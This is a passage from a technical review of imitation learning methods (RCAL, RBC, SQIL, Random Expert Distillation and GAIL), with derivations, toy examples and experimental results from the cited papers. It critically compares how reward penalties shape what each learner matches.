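The sampled penalty can also be smallest at the wrong scores. Suppose the light is green 70% of the time and the next scores are fixed. The correct score before the light is then 0.99 × 1.4 = 1.386. But the average absolute error is smallest at the median, 1.98, which would be correct if the light were always green. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2016), in *Difference of Convex Functions Programming Applied to Control with Expert Data*, describe the bias of such estimates as uncontrolled. They mention better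 estimators that average over similar transitions, but avoid the problem in their own experiments by using deterministic environments.

RCAL's objective is non-convex even without randomness. Suppose the current pair scores 0.99 and the next state offers two actions. The implied reward is zero if the next scores are 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, because either action can make the next state valuable. Halfway between these solutions, both next scores are 0.5 and the implied reward is 0.495. The penalty is therefore higher at the midpoint than at either end, which is impossible for a convex function.

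The 2016 paper optimises the penalty better by writing it as a difference of two convex functions. For convex f and g, |f − g| = 2 max(f, g) − (f + g). The method replaces the subtracted function with its tangent at the current point, which gives a convex upper bound, then minimises that bound and repeats. The objective never rises, but the method may stop at a local minimum. The paper compared it with plain gradient descent on 2,000 data sets from deterministic Garnets, using λ = 0.1 and the same number of updates for both. The new method produced a better policy 86.6% of the time, so some of RCAL's earlier error came from the optimiser.

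### Fitting the scores with trees

The original RCAL used boosting, which builds a function by adding up many small decision trees. All scores start at zero. In each round, the algorithm works out which scores should rise and which should fall, and trains a tree to predict these directions for any state-action pair.

The margin loss pushes the demonstrated action's score up and its strongest rival's score down, unless the margin is already satisfied. For each sampled transition with a positive implied reward, the penalty pushes the action's score down and the score of the best action in the next state up. If the implied reward is negative, it does the reverse. The algorithm weights the penalty's adjustments by λ, and those for the next state also by γ.

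The trees output only +1 or −1, and the step sizes are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. After the 30 trees used in the main experiments, every score lies between about −4 and 4, whatever the value of λ, so the number of trees also acts as a regulariser. Using trees also means that the user does not have to choose features by hand, as SCIRL and RE require.

### The Highway and Garnet experiments

Piot and colleagues tested RCAL with λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 throughout. The Highway task is a simulated three-lane road with random traffic, 729 states and five actions. Its reward favours speed, penalises leaving the road, penalises collisions more heavily and is otherwise neutral. For each trajectory length, they averaged results over 100 data sets of five demonstrated trajectories each.

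They also generated 100 Garnets in which an action leads to a cluster of nearby states, as in a noisy physical system. One state in ten gave a reward of 1 and the rest gave nothing.

The most informative baseline is the same boosted classifier with λ = 0. The experiments also included SCIRL and RE, but here without the true transition probabilities, so both methods planned from the recorded transitions using least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), a standard method for learning from a fixed data set. The experimenters ran everything twice, once with the demonstrations alone and once with 100 added trajectories of ten random steps each.

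| Task | Demonstrations only | With 100 random trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highway | RCAL beats the λ = 0 classifier; SCIRL and RE fail because LSPI does not converge | RCAL beats the λ = 0 classifier by a wide margin and roughly equals SCIRL |
| Garnets | RCAL is best, but only slightly ahead of the λ = 0 classifier | RCAL is clearly best |

On the Highway, RCAL matched SCIRL using 30 trees, compared with SCIRL's 3,645 features, and reached its best performance with less demonstration data. The gain on Garnets without extra transitions was small, which may be because demonstrated actions alone provide little information for the penalty. Adding the random trajectories makes it possible to compare what different actions lead to.

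These results are good evidence that a classifier can benefit from transitions without rewards. They are weaker evidence for the sparsity penalty, because both tasks had fairly sparse rewards. The paper has no experiment with dense rewards, which could have shown whether the penalty does harm when its assumption is false. The failures of SCIRL and RE also reflect LSPI's difficulty with little data more than a problem with inferring rewards.

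### A later test without extra transitions

In *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020) tested RCAL with neural networks trained only on the demonstrations. They rescaled the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, and averaged them over 50 repetitions.

| Task | Cloning, 1 trajectory | RCAL, 1 trajectory | Cloning, 7 | RCAL, 7 | Cloning, 15 | RCAL, 15 |
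| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot | 0.796 | 0.422 | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| CartPole | 0.321 | 0.233 | 0.819 | 0.894 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| LunarLander | 0.575 | 0.540 | 0.938 | 0.914 | 0.968 | 0.970 |
| BeamRider | 0.124 | 0.304 | 0.270 | 0.547 | 0.401 | 0.721 |

With one trajectory, the penalty badly hurt performance on Acrobot, where the learner must swing a jointed arm up to a given height. It seems to have helped on the Atari game BeamRider, but the standard errors there are about 0.2, so even the largest gap is not very convincing. On the other tasks the differences are mostly small.

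Jarrett and colleagues object that penalising the size of implied rewards adds bias. Their method instead uses the free constant in each state to model how often the demonstrator visits that state. It matched or beat both cloning and RCAL on every task. However, they were testing their own rival to RCAL, and RCAL ran without the random transitions that had helped it most in 2014. Still, the Acrobot result shows that the penalty is not a safe default when only demonstrations are available.

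### Squares instead of absolute values

Reddy, Dragan and Levine adapted RCAL to soft Q-functions and neural networks. Their regularised behaviour cloning loss, RBC, is

L_RBC(θ) = L(θ) + λ δ²(D_demo ∪ D_samp, 0)

The first term is the ordinary cloning loss. The second is the average squared soft Bellman error with the reward set to zero, over the demonstrations and over transitions the learner collects. For each transition, this error is Q(s,a) − γV(s′), the single-sample estimate of the implied reward.

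RBC replaces the margin loss with the log-loss, the maximum with the soft value, and the absolute value with the square. Reddy and colleagues chose the square to make the penalty continuously differentiable. They also replaced RCAL's fixed data set with fresh rollouts of the current policy, so that the penalty covers the states the learner reaches. These rollouts require access to the environment, which RCAL does not need.

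They still describe the penalty as a sparsity prior, which is misleading for the squared version. Suppose a route takes two steps, and the demonstrations imply that it must be worth 2 at the start. With γ = 0.99, the absolute-value penalty is smallest when the reward is 2 on the first step and exactly 0 on the second. The squared penalty is smallest when the rewards are about 1.01 and 1.00. On a longer route, the squared penalty would spread the reward over every step.

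The squared penalty is largest for the kind of reward that a sparsity prior should favour. A single reward of 100 for arriving gives a penalty of 10,000, whereas a hundred rewards of 1 along the way give a total penalty of 100. An absolute-value penalty would be 100 in both cases. The squared penalty therefore acts as a Gaussian prior on the rewards.

The name fits RCAL better, but its published version did not produce exact zeros either. After 30 boosting rounds, each score is a sum of the terms ±1, ±1/2 and so on up to ±1/30. No such sum is exactly 0.99 times another (arithmetic modulo 29 rules it out), so every sampled implied reward is nonzero. Sparsity is a property of the penalty's ideal minimum, which boosting only approaches.

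RBC's penalty, like RCAL's, pulls Q(s,a) towards the discounted value of the next state, and so passes value back from demonstrated states to the states that lead to them. This doesn't require an absolute-value penalty or implied rewards that are exactly zero. SQIL, which Reddy and colleagues derive from RBC, also relies on this backward flow of value, but sets the rewards to fixed numbers.

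## From penalised cloning to reinforcement learning with constant rewards

Reddy and colleagues went on to drop the cloning loss from RBC altogether. Their algorithm, soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), is a modified form of soft Q-learning, which fits a Q-function by reducing the squared soft Bellman error on stored transitions. They made three changes:

- The store, called a replay buffer, starts out with the demonstrations in it, each with a reward of 1.
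- The learner acts with probabilities proportional to exp Q(s,a) and adds every new transition to the buffer with a reward of 0.
- Each training batch contains equal numbers of demonstrated and new transitions.

The loss is

δ²(D_demo, 1) + λ_samp δ²(D_samp, 0)

where λ_samp is the weight on the learner's own transitions. Soft Q-learning can use transitions that the current policy did not produce, so the learner benefits from the demonstrations in the buffer even if it never reaches those states itself.

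Reddy and colleagues summarise the method as a reward of 1 for matching the demonstrated action in a demonstrated state. The algorithm differs slightly, because it gives a reward of 1 only to the demonstrator's transitions. If the learner brakes exactly where the demonstrator braked, the learner's transition still gets a reward of 0. This difference causes the reward to decay during training, as a later example shows.

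### Completing the square

SQIL has no term for the probability of the demonstrated action, so its link to cloning is not obvious. The link comes from rearranging the RBC loss. Take one demonstration with states s₀ to s_T, and write the implied reward of each transition as

Rₜ = Q(sₜ,aₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁)

On the learner's own transitions, RBC's penalty already has the same form as SQIL's loss, so we can set that part aside. The rest of the loss is the cloning term plus the penalty on the demonstration:

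Σₜ [ V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ,aₜ) ] + λ Σₜ Rₜ²

Since Q(sₜ,aₜ) = Rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), each cloning term equals

V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁) − Rₜ

Now combine the −Rₜ with the penalty and complete the square:

λRₜ² − Rₜ = λ( Rₜ − 1/(2λ) )² − 1/(4λ)

The squared term is the soft Bellman error for a reward of 1/(2λ), and the last term is a constant that doesn't affect training. The reward for the demonstrated action comes from the part of the cloning loss that raised that action's Q-value.

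What remains is the sum of V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁) over the demonstration. If γ = 1, the values cancel in pairs and leave V(s₀) − V(s_T). If the demonstration also ends in an absorbing state with a value of zero, only V(s₀) is left. The loss on the demonstration is then, up to a constant,

λ Σₜ ( Rₜ − 1/(2λ) )² + V(s₀)

Reddy and colleagues also assume that all demonstrations start in the same state, so V(s₀) is a single quantity. Dropping V(s₀) and setting the reward to 1 gives SQIL.

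The start-state assumption is harmless, because with several start states the leftover term is a sum of their values. The other assumptions need more care. A reward of 1/(2λ) equals 1 only at λ = 1/2. Other values of λ change the problem, because the reward changes (to 5 at λ = 0.1, for example) while the entropy bonus keeps a weight of 1. An absorbing state has a soft value of zero only if the agent has no choice of action there. With two actions, the agent would collect an entropy bonus of up to log 2 at every step, which adds up to infinity at γ = 1.

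Most implementations use a γ below 1. The values then cancel only partly, and the leftover is

V(s₀) + (1 − γ) [ V(s₁) + V(s₂) + … + V(s_{T−1}) ]

with V(s_T) still zero. At γ = 0.99, each later state has a weight of only 0.01, but in a demonstration of 1,000 steps these weights add up to about 10, compared with 1 for the starting state. So SQIL usually drops a penalty on the values of all demonstrated states. Weighting step t by γᵗ would restore the exact cancellation, but it would also make imitation errors late in the episode count for less.

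The derivation differentiates the whole squared error, including V(sₜ₊₁), but most deep Q-learning implementations treat the target r + γV(sₜ₊₁) as a constant in each update. They therefore don't follow the gradient of this loss exactly.

### A two-state loop

A small example with two states, D and X, shows what SQIL adds to cloning. In D, the action *stay* leads back to D and the action *drift* leads to X. In X, the action *back* leads to D and *stay* leads to X again. The demonstrator always chooses *stay* in D, and the demonstrations never visit X.

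This calculation assigns a reward of 1 to staying in D and 0 to everything else, then solves the soft Bellman equation at temperature 1. It leaves out the learner's own transitions that stay in D, which get a reward of 0.

With γ = 0, the Q-values are just the rewards. In D they are 1 and 0, so the learner stays with probability 0.731. In X both are 0, so it goes back with probability 0.5.

With γ = 0.9, the soft values are about 11.70 for D and 10.94 for X. In X, the Q-value is 0.9 × 11.70 = 10.53 for going back and 0.9 × 10.94 = 9.84 for staying. The difference of 0.69 makes the probability of going back 0.665. In D, the same difference plus the reward of 1 raises the probability of staying to 0.844.

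| Learner | Probability of staying in D | Probability of going back from X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning, unlimited data | 1 | Not determined |
| Reward 1, γ = 0 | 0.731 | 0.5 |
| Reward 1, γ = 0.9 | 0.844 | 0.665 |
| Reward 5, γ = 0.9 | Over 0.999 | 0.989 |

A cloned network drifts out of D less often, but a learner trained with the constant reward returns more often from X, where the cloning loss doesn't constrain the network. If a cloned network drifts from D 1% of the time and returns from X 1% of the time, it spends half its time in X in the long run. The learner with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9 drifts far more often but spends only about 19% of its time in X.

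The last row shows that much of the remaining error comes from the entropy bonus, which is large compared with a reward of 1. A user can reduce this error by raising the reward, lowering the temperature or always choosing the action with the highest Q-value. With the last option, the agent in this loop reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour in D and always returns from X.

### What the dropped values did

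We can now see what happens without the leftover term. Suppose the learner has only the demonstrations from the loop, with γ = 0.9. SQIL's loss is zero whenever

Q(D, stay) = 1 + 0.9 V(D)

The probability of staying is exp( Q(D, stay) − V(D) ), which then equals exp( 1 − 0.1 V(D) ). If V(D) is just above 10, the learner almost always stays. But if V(D) is 20, it stays only 37% of the time, even though SQIL's loss is still zero. The loss fixes the relation between the demonstrated action's Q-value and the next state's value, but it doesn't push down the Q-value of drifting.

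The leftover term provides that push because, for each step in D, it is V(D) − 0.9V(D), or 0.1V(D), which is smaller when drifting has a low Q-value. On the same data, RBC makes the probability of staying approach 1, as cloning does. It also brings the implied reward of staying to 0, where the penalty is zero. So on demonstrations alone, RBC implies a reward of 0 for the demonstrated action, while SQIL implies 1.

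SQIL must learn from experience to lower the Q-value of drifting. When the learner drifts, the new transition has a reward of 0 and ties the Q-value of drifting to the value of X. SQIL therefore needs to interact with the environment, or at least to have transitions for the actions the demonstrator did not take.

Reddy and colleagues write that SQIL and a regularised form of cloning solve a similar optimisation problem, which is more accurate than their claim that the two are equivalent. The algebra shows where a constant reward could come from, but SQIL drops a term that is a major part of the cloning loss. That term also matters in distribution matching, where it represents the learner's expected reward.

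### Why the reward decays

As the learner improves, it performs more of the demonstrated actions, and each one enters the buffer with a reward of 0. The Q-function can't give two different values to the same state and action, so it fits an average. For λ_samp = 1, Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, gives the effective reward as

ρ_E(s,a) / ( ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_L(s,a) )

where ρ_E and ρ_L are the shares of the demonstrator's and the learner's transitions at that pair. An action that only the demonstrator takes has an effective reward of 1. If both take it equally often, the effective reward is 0.5. For other weights, λ_samp multiplies ρ_L.

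The balanced batches limit this decay. Without them, the buffer might eventually hold a million new transitions alongside a thousand demonstrated ones, and the effective reward for imitation would approach zero. Reddy and colleagues give a lower limit of 1/(1 + λ_samp) for the effective reward with balanced batches. By Jensen's inequality, this limit holds for the average over demonstrated transitions, but it can fail for a single action. If the learner takes a demonstrated action three times as often as the demonstrator did, its effective reward at λ_samp = 1 is 0.25, below the limit of 0.5.

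In the two-state loop, the decay stops when the reward and the policy are consistent with each other. With γ = 0.9 and λ_samp = 1, this happens when the learner stays in D on about 52% of all steps, so the effective reward is 1/1.52, or 0.66. The learner still has a reason to return to D, but a weaker one. The probability of staying in D falls from 0.844 to 0.742, and the probability of going back from X falls from 0.665 to 0.598.

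Reddy and colleagues found that the decay did no harm if they stopped training once the squared soft Bellman error had settled at a minimum. This rule does not need the true reward. But their supporting training curves come from only two random seeds, and the loss may settle well before or after the policy is at its best.

### Whether SQIL recovers the demonstrator

Reddy and colleagues did not prove that SQIL matches the demonstrator's state occupancy with unlimited demonstrations, and the loop at temperature 1 is a counterexample. The demonstrator spends all its time in D, while the learner with the decayed reward spends about 70% of its time there, however many demonstrations it has.

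Demonstrators who act at random raise a different problem. In the earlier example, a driver brakes at a junction 90% of the time. If the episode ends at the junction and the learner also brakes 90% of the time, both actions have an effective reward of 0.5. The soft-optimal policy would then choose each action half the time, so matching the driver is not a stable outcome. At temperature 1 and λ_samp = 1, the consistent solution is to brake about 60% of the time, whereas cloning would learn to brake 90% of the time.

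A lower temperature helps. At 0.1, the consistent solution is to brake about 83% of the time, and this approaches 90% as the temperature falls to zero. This is possible only because the effective reward changes with the learner's behaviour. If the learner brakes too rarely, braking becomes more rewarding relative to carrying on. The decay is therefore useful in this respect, but it also means that the learner's target keeps changing. Garg and colleagues make the related criticism that SQIL's updates have no unique point of convergence.

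A truly fixed reward is easier to analyse. Ciosek studies a reward of 1 for any demonstrated action in a demonstrated state, whether the demonstrator or the agent takes it, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises its average reward per step, with no entropy bonus. If the demonstrator is deterministic, an agent with an average reward close to 1 must agree with the demonstrator almost all the time. The agent can need some steps to recover from each disagreement, but their number depends on the mixing time, which measures how quickly the demonstrator's behaviour stops depending on its starting point. With enough data, the agent's occupancy therefore comes close to the demonstrator's.

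For 100 states, a mixing time of 10 steps and a total variation distance of 0.1, the theorem requires at least eight billion recorded steps. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Far fewer steps may be enough in practice, so the theorem is more useful for showing that the approach is sound than for deciding how much data to collect.

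The proof cannot extend to random demonstrators. Ciosek points out that every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so maximising such a reward cannot guarantee that the agent reproduces a mixture of actions. The theorem also does not cover SQIL, because SQIL's effective reward changes during training.

### Other methods with constant rewards

Two other groups developed constant-reward methods at about the same time. *Sample Efficient Imitation Learning for Continuous Control* (Sasaki, Yohira and Kawaguchi, 2019) starts from a different form of the inverse reinforcement learning objective. *Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) starts from the support of the demonstrator's policy, the set of state-action pairs the demonstrator might produce. Its ideal reward is 1 on the support and 0 elsewhere.

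That reward works badly with continuous actions. A learner that explores at random will almost never hit the exact steering angle the demonstrator used, and every other angle gets the same zero. Wang and colleagues therefore use a smoother reward, which gives similar actions similar rewards. They take a neural network with fixed random weights and train a second network to predict its outputs on the demonstrated pairs. The prediction error is usually small near the demonstrations and larger elsewhere, so they set the reward to exp(−σ × error) and choose σ to give most demonstrated pairs a reward close to 1. The reward stays fixed while the learner trains.

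This avoids the decay but has its own weaknesses. If a demonstrator sometimes takes every possible action, the support covers everything and the ideal reward is the same everywhere. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that cloning would be good enough anyway with unlimited data. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that the method works well with sufficient demonstrations but performs worse when they are sparse. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) warns that it may also perform poorly when the learner starts far from the demonstrator's behaviour. To address this, the paper estimates the learner's distribution as well as the demonstrator's, which makes the reward depend on the learner again.

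### Experiments from shifted starting states

Reddy and colleagues designed their main tests around states that the demonstrations don't cover. In Car Racing, a game in which the learner sees only images, they collected 20 demonstrations of a car that starts parallel to the track. They then started the learner's episodes with the car rotated by 90 degrees. To recover, the learner had to make a tight turn that never appears in the demonstrations.

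They compared SQIL with cloning and with Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and rewards the learner when the discriminator can't tell them apart. The scores are average rewards over 100 episodes after training, with standard errors over three random seeds.

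| Car Racing | Shifted start | Same start as the demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | −45 ± 18 | 698 ± 10 |
| GAIL | −97 ± 3 | −66 ± 8 |
| SQIL | 375 ± 19 | 704 ± 6 |
| Demonstrator | 480 ± 11 | 704 ± 79 |

From the usual start, cloning does as well as SQIL. From the shifted start, the cloned policy tends to drive straight onto the grass, while SQIL turns back onto the road and gets 78% of the demonstrator's score. GAIL does no better than random actions even without the shift, probably because it is hard to train a discriminator on images. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how constant rewards compare with a well-trained discriminator.

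The comparison with cloning doesn't isolate the effect of the objective either, because SQIL trained by interacting with the game from the shifted start, while cloning had only the demonstrations. The result shows that SQIL, unlike cloning, can learn from such interaction without receiving the game's reward.

In Lunar Lander, the learner must land a small spacecraft. The demonstrations consisted of 100 episodes, and in the shifted condition the learner started from a position that never appeared in them. Reddy and colleagues also removed parts of SQIL one at a time. Each score is the best success rate over 100 consecutive training episodes, with standard errors over five seeds.

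| Lunar Lander | Shifted start | Same start as the demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.93 ± 0.03 |
| GAIL | 0.67 ± 0.04 | 0.93 ± 0.03 |
| SQIL | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 0.88 ± 0.03 |
| SQIL without its own transitions (λ_samp = 0) | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 0.87 ± 0.02 |
| SQIL with γ = 0 | 0.41 ± 0.02 | 0.84 ± 0.02 |
| SQIL with uniformly random rollouts | 0.47 ± 0.02 | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| RBC | 0.66 ± 0.02 | 0.89 ± 0.01 |
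| Demonstrator | 0.93 ± 0.03 | 0.89 ± 0.31 |

Without the shift, every method does well and cloning is slightly ahead of SQIL. The differences appear when the learner starts somewhere new.

Setting γ to 0 removes all information about where actions lead, and success falls by more than half to 0.41, which is still far above cloning's 0.07. The two-state loop suggests a reason. With γ = 0, the zero rewards make the learner choose at random in unfamiliar states, and random actions sometimes lead back to familiar ones, whereas a cloned network may keep repeating the same mistake. Random rollouts also do worse than the learner's own, even though they contain information about transitions, probably because they cover fewer of the states that a partly trained lander reaches.

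Setting λ_samp, the weight on the learner's own transitions, to 0 reduced SQIL's success from 0.89 to 0.12, even though the weight in the full version was only 10⁻⁶. One possible explanation is that many Q-functions fit the demonstrations almost perfectly, as in the loop, and even a tiny weight is enough to select among them. Without the shift, the version with λ_samp = 0 still reached 0.87. Q-functions that fit the demonstrations but fail to imitate them are therefore possible solutions, though training didn't find them in this case.

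These weights also limit what we can learn about the decay from the experiments. Reddy and colleagues recommend λ_samp = 1 as a default, but they used 0.01 for Car Racing and 10⁻⁶ for Lunar Lander. At those weights, the average effective reward can't fall below 0.99, so the decay is negligible in the two most impressive results.

Reddy and colleagues had expected RBC to perform about as well as SQIL, but it scored lower. They suggest that the penalty on V(s₀) is the cause. This is plausible, since penalising the value of demonstrated states also makes those states less attractive to return to. But RBC and SQIL may also differ in the size of the reward relative to the entropy bonus, and with γ below 1 the penalty also applies to later states. Adding only V(s₀) to SQIL would be a cleaner test.

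SQIL also beat cloning and GAIL on the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, with three seeds each. Its advantage over GAIL depended partly on how GAIL handled episode endings. The original version of GAIL has a built-in bias about whether episodes should end. Where this bias suited the task, the original GAIL beat SQIL, with a success rate of 0.98 on the shifted Lunar Lander and a higher score on Breakout.

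On two simulated robots, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, SQIL did better than cloning and about as well as GAIL. This evidence is weaker because the scores for cloning and GAIL came from an earlier software release, while SQIL's scores were its best over ten consecutive training episodes. Reporting the best stretch, as was also done for Lunar Lander, hides any later decline.

### Later tests and failures

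Garg and colleagues later confirmed SQIL's main advantage on a task much like the two-state loop, with episodes of 100 steps. The single demonstration never entered one state, but the learner landed there by chance half the time. SQIL earned the full reward of 100 in all five seeds, compared with 54 ± 5 for cloning, which learned the wrong action in that state.

Ciosek reimplemented SQIL for four simulated robots in the PyBullet simulator, again with five seeds. Given 16 demonstrated episodes, SQIL, GAIL and the two other methods that interact with the environment all worked well, and only cloning did not. SQIL also trained relatively quickly, taking about 95 minutes on one robot, compared with 214 minutes for GAIL (and 17 seconds for cloning).

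Other researchers also saw SQIL's performance rise and then fall. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020) trained each method for twice the training time used to tune it. SQIL's performance dropped in some of these runs, most severely with continuous actions, and the paper links this to the decaying reward. It adds that early stopping is hard to use because someone who needs imitation learning usually has no reward function for monitoring the policy. The Bellman error rule partly answers this objection, if it works beyond the tasks on which Reddy and colleagues tried it.

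Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, report a "catastrophic collapse" of SQIL on PyBullet robots over five runs. They treat SQIL as a special case of their own algorithm, AdRIL, in which the discriminator never changes. Like SQIL, AdRIL gives a reward of 1 to demonstrated pairs, but it gives a small negative reward to pairs from earlier rollouts and updates these rewards as the policy changes. AdRIL did not collapse on the same tasks. In their view, SQIL lacks AdRIL's guarantees about the quality of the policy and needs early stopping because it leaves out these updates.

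Two groups got surprisingly different results from SQIL in the same simulator. Ciosek left the entropy term out of the policy update and used a small, fixed amount of exploration noise. That may have made training more stable, but neither paper isolates the cause.

SQIL also seems to need more than a few demonstrations and some access to the environment. Garg and colleagues found it uncompetitive on simulated robots with a single demonstration, and on tasks where the learner had only recorded data. On Atari with 20 demonstrations, their method had three to seven times the normalised score of earlier methods such as SQIL. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that matched or beat SQIL on all six simulated robots they tested. These poor results all come from papers that propose a competing method, which the researchers may have tuned more carefully than SQIL.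 But Ciosek also proposes a competitor, and SQIL worked well in those tests. The instability is harder to dismiss, because several groups observed it independently and the decaying reward plausibly explains it.

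## How a penalty on rewards decides what is matched

SQIL sets its rewards in advance, and its derivation doesn't ensure that the learner ends up behaving like the demonstrator. The min-max objective of inverse reinforcement learning does ensure some kind of match, and the reward penalty ψ(r) determines which kind, because each penalty corresponds to a different measure of distance between the learner's occupancy and the demonstrator's.

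### The convex conjugate

The operation that turns a reward penalty into a distance is the convex conjugate. For a function ψ of one number, it is

ψ\*(x) = max over y of [ xy − ψ(y) ]

At a single state-action pair, let x be the demonstrator's occupancy minus the learner's, and let y be the reward. The demonstrator then receives xy more reward than the learner. Subtracting the penalty ψ(y) gives the demonstrator's net lead, and ψ\*(x) is the largest net lead that any reward can produce.

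With ψ(y) = y², the best reward for a gap x is x/2 and the conjugate is x²/4. A gap of 0.4 gives a reward of 0.2 and a conjugate of 0.04. If we weaken the penalty to 0.1y², the best reward for the same gap rises to 2 and the conjugate to 0.4, so weakening the penalty on rewards strengthens the penalty on mismatches.

In a full problem there is one gap and one reward for every state-action pair. Writing ρ_E for the demonstrator's occupancy and ρ for the learner's, the min-max objective is

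max over r, min over π: Σ r(s,a) [ ρ_E(s,a) − ρ(s,a) ] − H(π) − ψ(r)

Ho and Ermon prove that the maximum and the minimum can change places. The objective is concave in r and convex in ρ, and the possible occupancies form a compact convex set, so a standard minimax theorem applies. Once the maximum is on the inside, the terms containing r are exactly the conjugate, which leaves

min over π: ψ\*(ρ_E − ρ) − H(π)

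So inferring a reward and then training on it gives the same policy as directly minimising ψ\* minus the entropy. (Ho and Ermon use costs instead of rewards, which reverses the sign inside ψ\*.) The result relies on the entropy term, because without it reinforcement learning on the inferred reward could return a different policy that earns as much reward but does not resemble the demonstrator's.

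Without a penalty, the conjugate is zero when the two occupancies are identical and infinite otherwise. The rewards then act as Lagrange multipliers for the constraint ρ = ρ_E. With random transitions and limited data, this constraint may be impossible to satisfy. It was impossible in the earlier traffic-light example, which is why the min-max loss kept falling by 0.2h as the bonus h for green lights grew. Adding a penalty of ch² stops the growth at h = 0.1/c.

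### What common penalties measure

Suppose the demonstrator spends 90% of its time in the lane, 10% on the shoulder and none in the ditch, while the learner spends 80% in the lane, 15% on the shoulder and 5% in the ditch. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that each place has only one action and that the places lie one metre apart. The table gives the value of the conjugate for this learner.

| Penalty on the reward | What the learner minimises, apart from −H(π) | In the example |
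| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Zero for identical occupancies, otherwise infinite | Infinite |
| No reward may exceed R in size | 2R × total variation distance | 0.2R |
| Rewards may change by at most K per metre | K × Wasserstein-1 distance | 0.15K |
| c × average of r² over the demonstrations | χ² divergence / (4c) | Infinite |
| GAIL's penalty | Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to a constant | 0.043 |
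| λ × sum of absolute rewards | Zero if no gap exceeds λ, otherwise infinite | Zero if λ is at least 0.1 |

If the only restriction on the reward is a maximum size R, the reward that best separates the demonstrator from the learner is R in states where the demonstrator spends more time and −R in states where it spends less. The resulting gap in total reward is R times the sum of the absolute differences in time spent, or 2R times the total variation distance. This distance ignores how far apart states are, so driving a centimetre from the demonstrator's path counts as much as driving far from it. When states are continuous, the distance between a finite recording and a learner with a smooth distribution is always at its maximum.

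Limiting how fast rewards can change gives the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least total distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, 10% must move from the shoulder to the lane and 5% from the ditch to the shoulder, so the distance is 0.15 metres. A centimetre's deviation now adds almost nothing to the distance. But someone has to choose the units, and it is hard to say how many metres of lane position equal one metre per second of speed.

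Garg and colleagues list these two cases together with the squared penalty, which we can solve one pair at a time. Maximising r(ρ_E − ρ) − cρ_E r² gives

r = (1 − ρ/ρ_E) / (2c)

The resulting sum is the χ² divergence, Σ (ρ_E − ρ)²/ρ_E, divided by 4c. It is infinite in the example because the learner visits the ditch and the demonstrator never does. The penalty averages only over demonstrated pairs, so the reward in the ditch can fall indefinitely without increasing the penalty. This kind of squared penalty does little to solve the problem of unrecorded states, which was one reason for adding a penalty. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* that it doesn't make rewards smooth either, because it limits their size but still lets neighbouring states have very different rewards.

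The squared penalty also prevents an exact match unless the demonstrator acts uniformly at random. If ρ = ρ_E, every reward in the formula is zero, and the soft-optimal policy for zero rewards is uniform. For the driver who brakes at a junction 90% of the time in a one-step episode, the solution brakes 78% of the time at c = 0.5 and 88% of the time at c = 0.05. Some mismatch must remain to produce the reward that outweighs the entropy bonus.

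### GAIL's penalty

GAIL allows any positive reward and charges the average of r − log(1 − e^(−r)) over the demonstrations. This looks arbitrary until we put it into the conjugate. The r in the penalty cancels the demonstrator's expected reward, and each pair contributes

−ρ r + ρ_E log(1 − e^(−r))

Setting D = e^(−r) turns this into ρ log D + ρ_E log(1 − D). That is the log-likelihood of a classifier in which D is the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. Finding the best reward is therefore the same problem as training GAIL's discriminator. The best classifier has D = ρ/(ρ + ρ_E), so the reward is

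r = −log D = log( 1 + ρ_E/ρ )

In the driving example, the rewards are 0.75 in the lane, 0.51 on the shoulder and 0 in the ditch. Substituting D back gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus 2 log 2. Ho and Ermon define this divergence as the sum of the KL divergences from each occupancy to their average. This sum can't exceed 2 log 2, even when the two occupancies don't overlap, so the penalty for visiting the ditch is finite.

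The GAIL experiments are a useful test of the penalty because two baselines differ from GAIL mainly in the rewards they allow. Feature expectation matching uses weighted sums of fixed features, with a weight vector of length at most 1. The conjugate is then the Euclidean distance between the two average feature vectors. The other baseline uses non-negative weights that sum to 1, and its conjugate is the largest gap in any single feature's average. In both cases, the learner can match every feature average and still behave differently from the demonstrator.

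All three methods used the same policy architecture and interacted with the environment the same amount. On the simulated Ant robot, both feature-based methods did worse than random actions. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance on the harder simulated-robot tasks, and on Humanoid it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data tested. Cloning never passed 60% on Humanoid, but it needed less data than GAIL on Reacher, a simple arm task.

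The experiments support the less restrictive penalty but provide little evidence about the entropy term, because Ho and Ermon set its weight to zero on every task except Reacher, where a weight of 0.001 brought a small improvement. Their proof that the policy is unique relies on this term.

### Sparse rewards and free mismatches

The sparsity prior gives a different sort of objective. With ψ(r) = λ Σ |r(s,a)|, each pair contributes the maximum of rx − λ|r|, where x is again the gap in occupancy. If x is between −λ and λ, any nonzero reward costs at least as much as it gains, so zero is a best choice and the conjugate is zero. If x is outside that range, a larger reward always gains more than it costs, and the conjugate is infinite. The learner's problem becomes

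maximise H(π) subject to |ρ_E(s,a) − ρ(s,a)| ≤ λ for every pair

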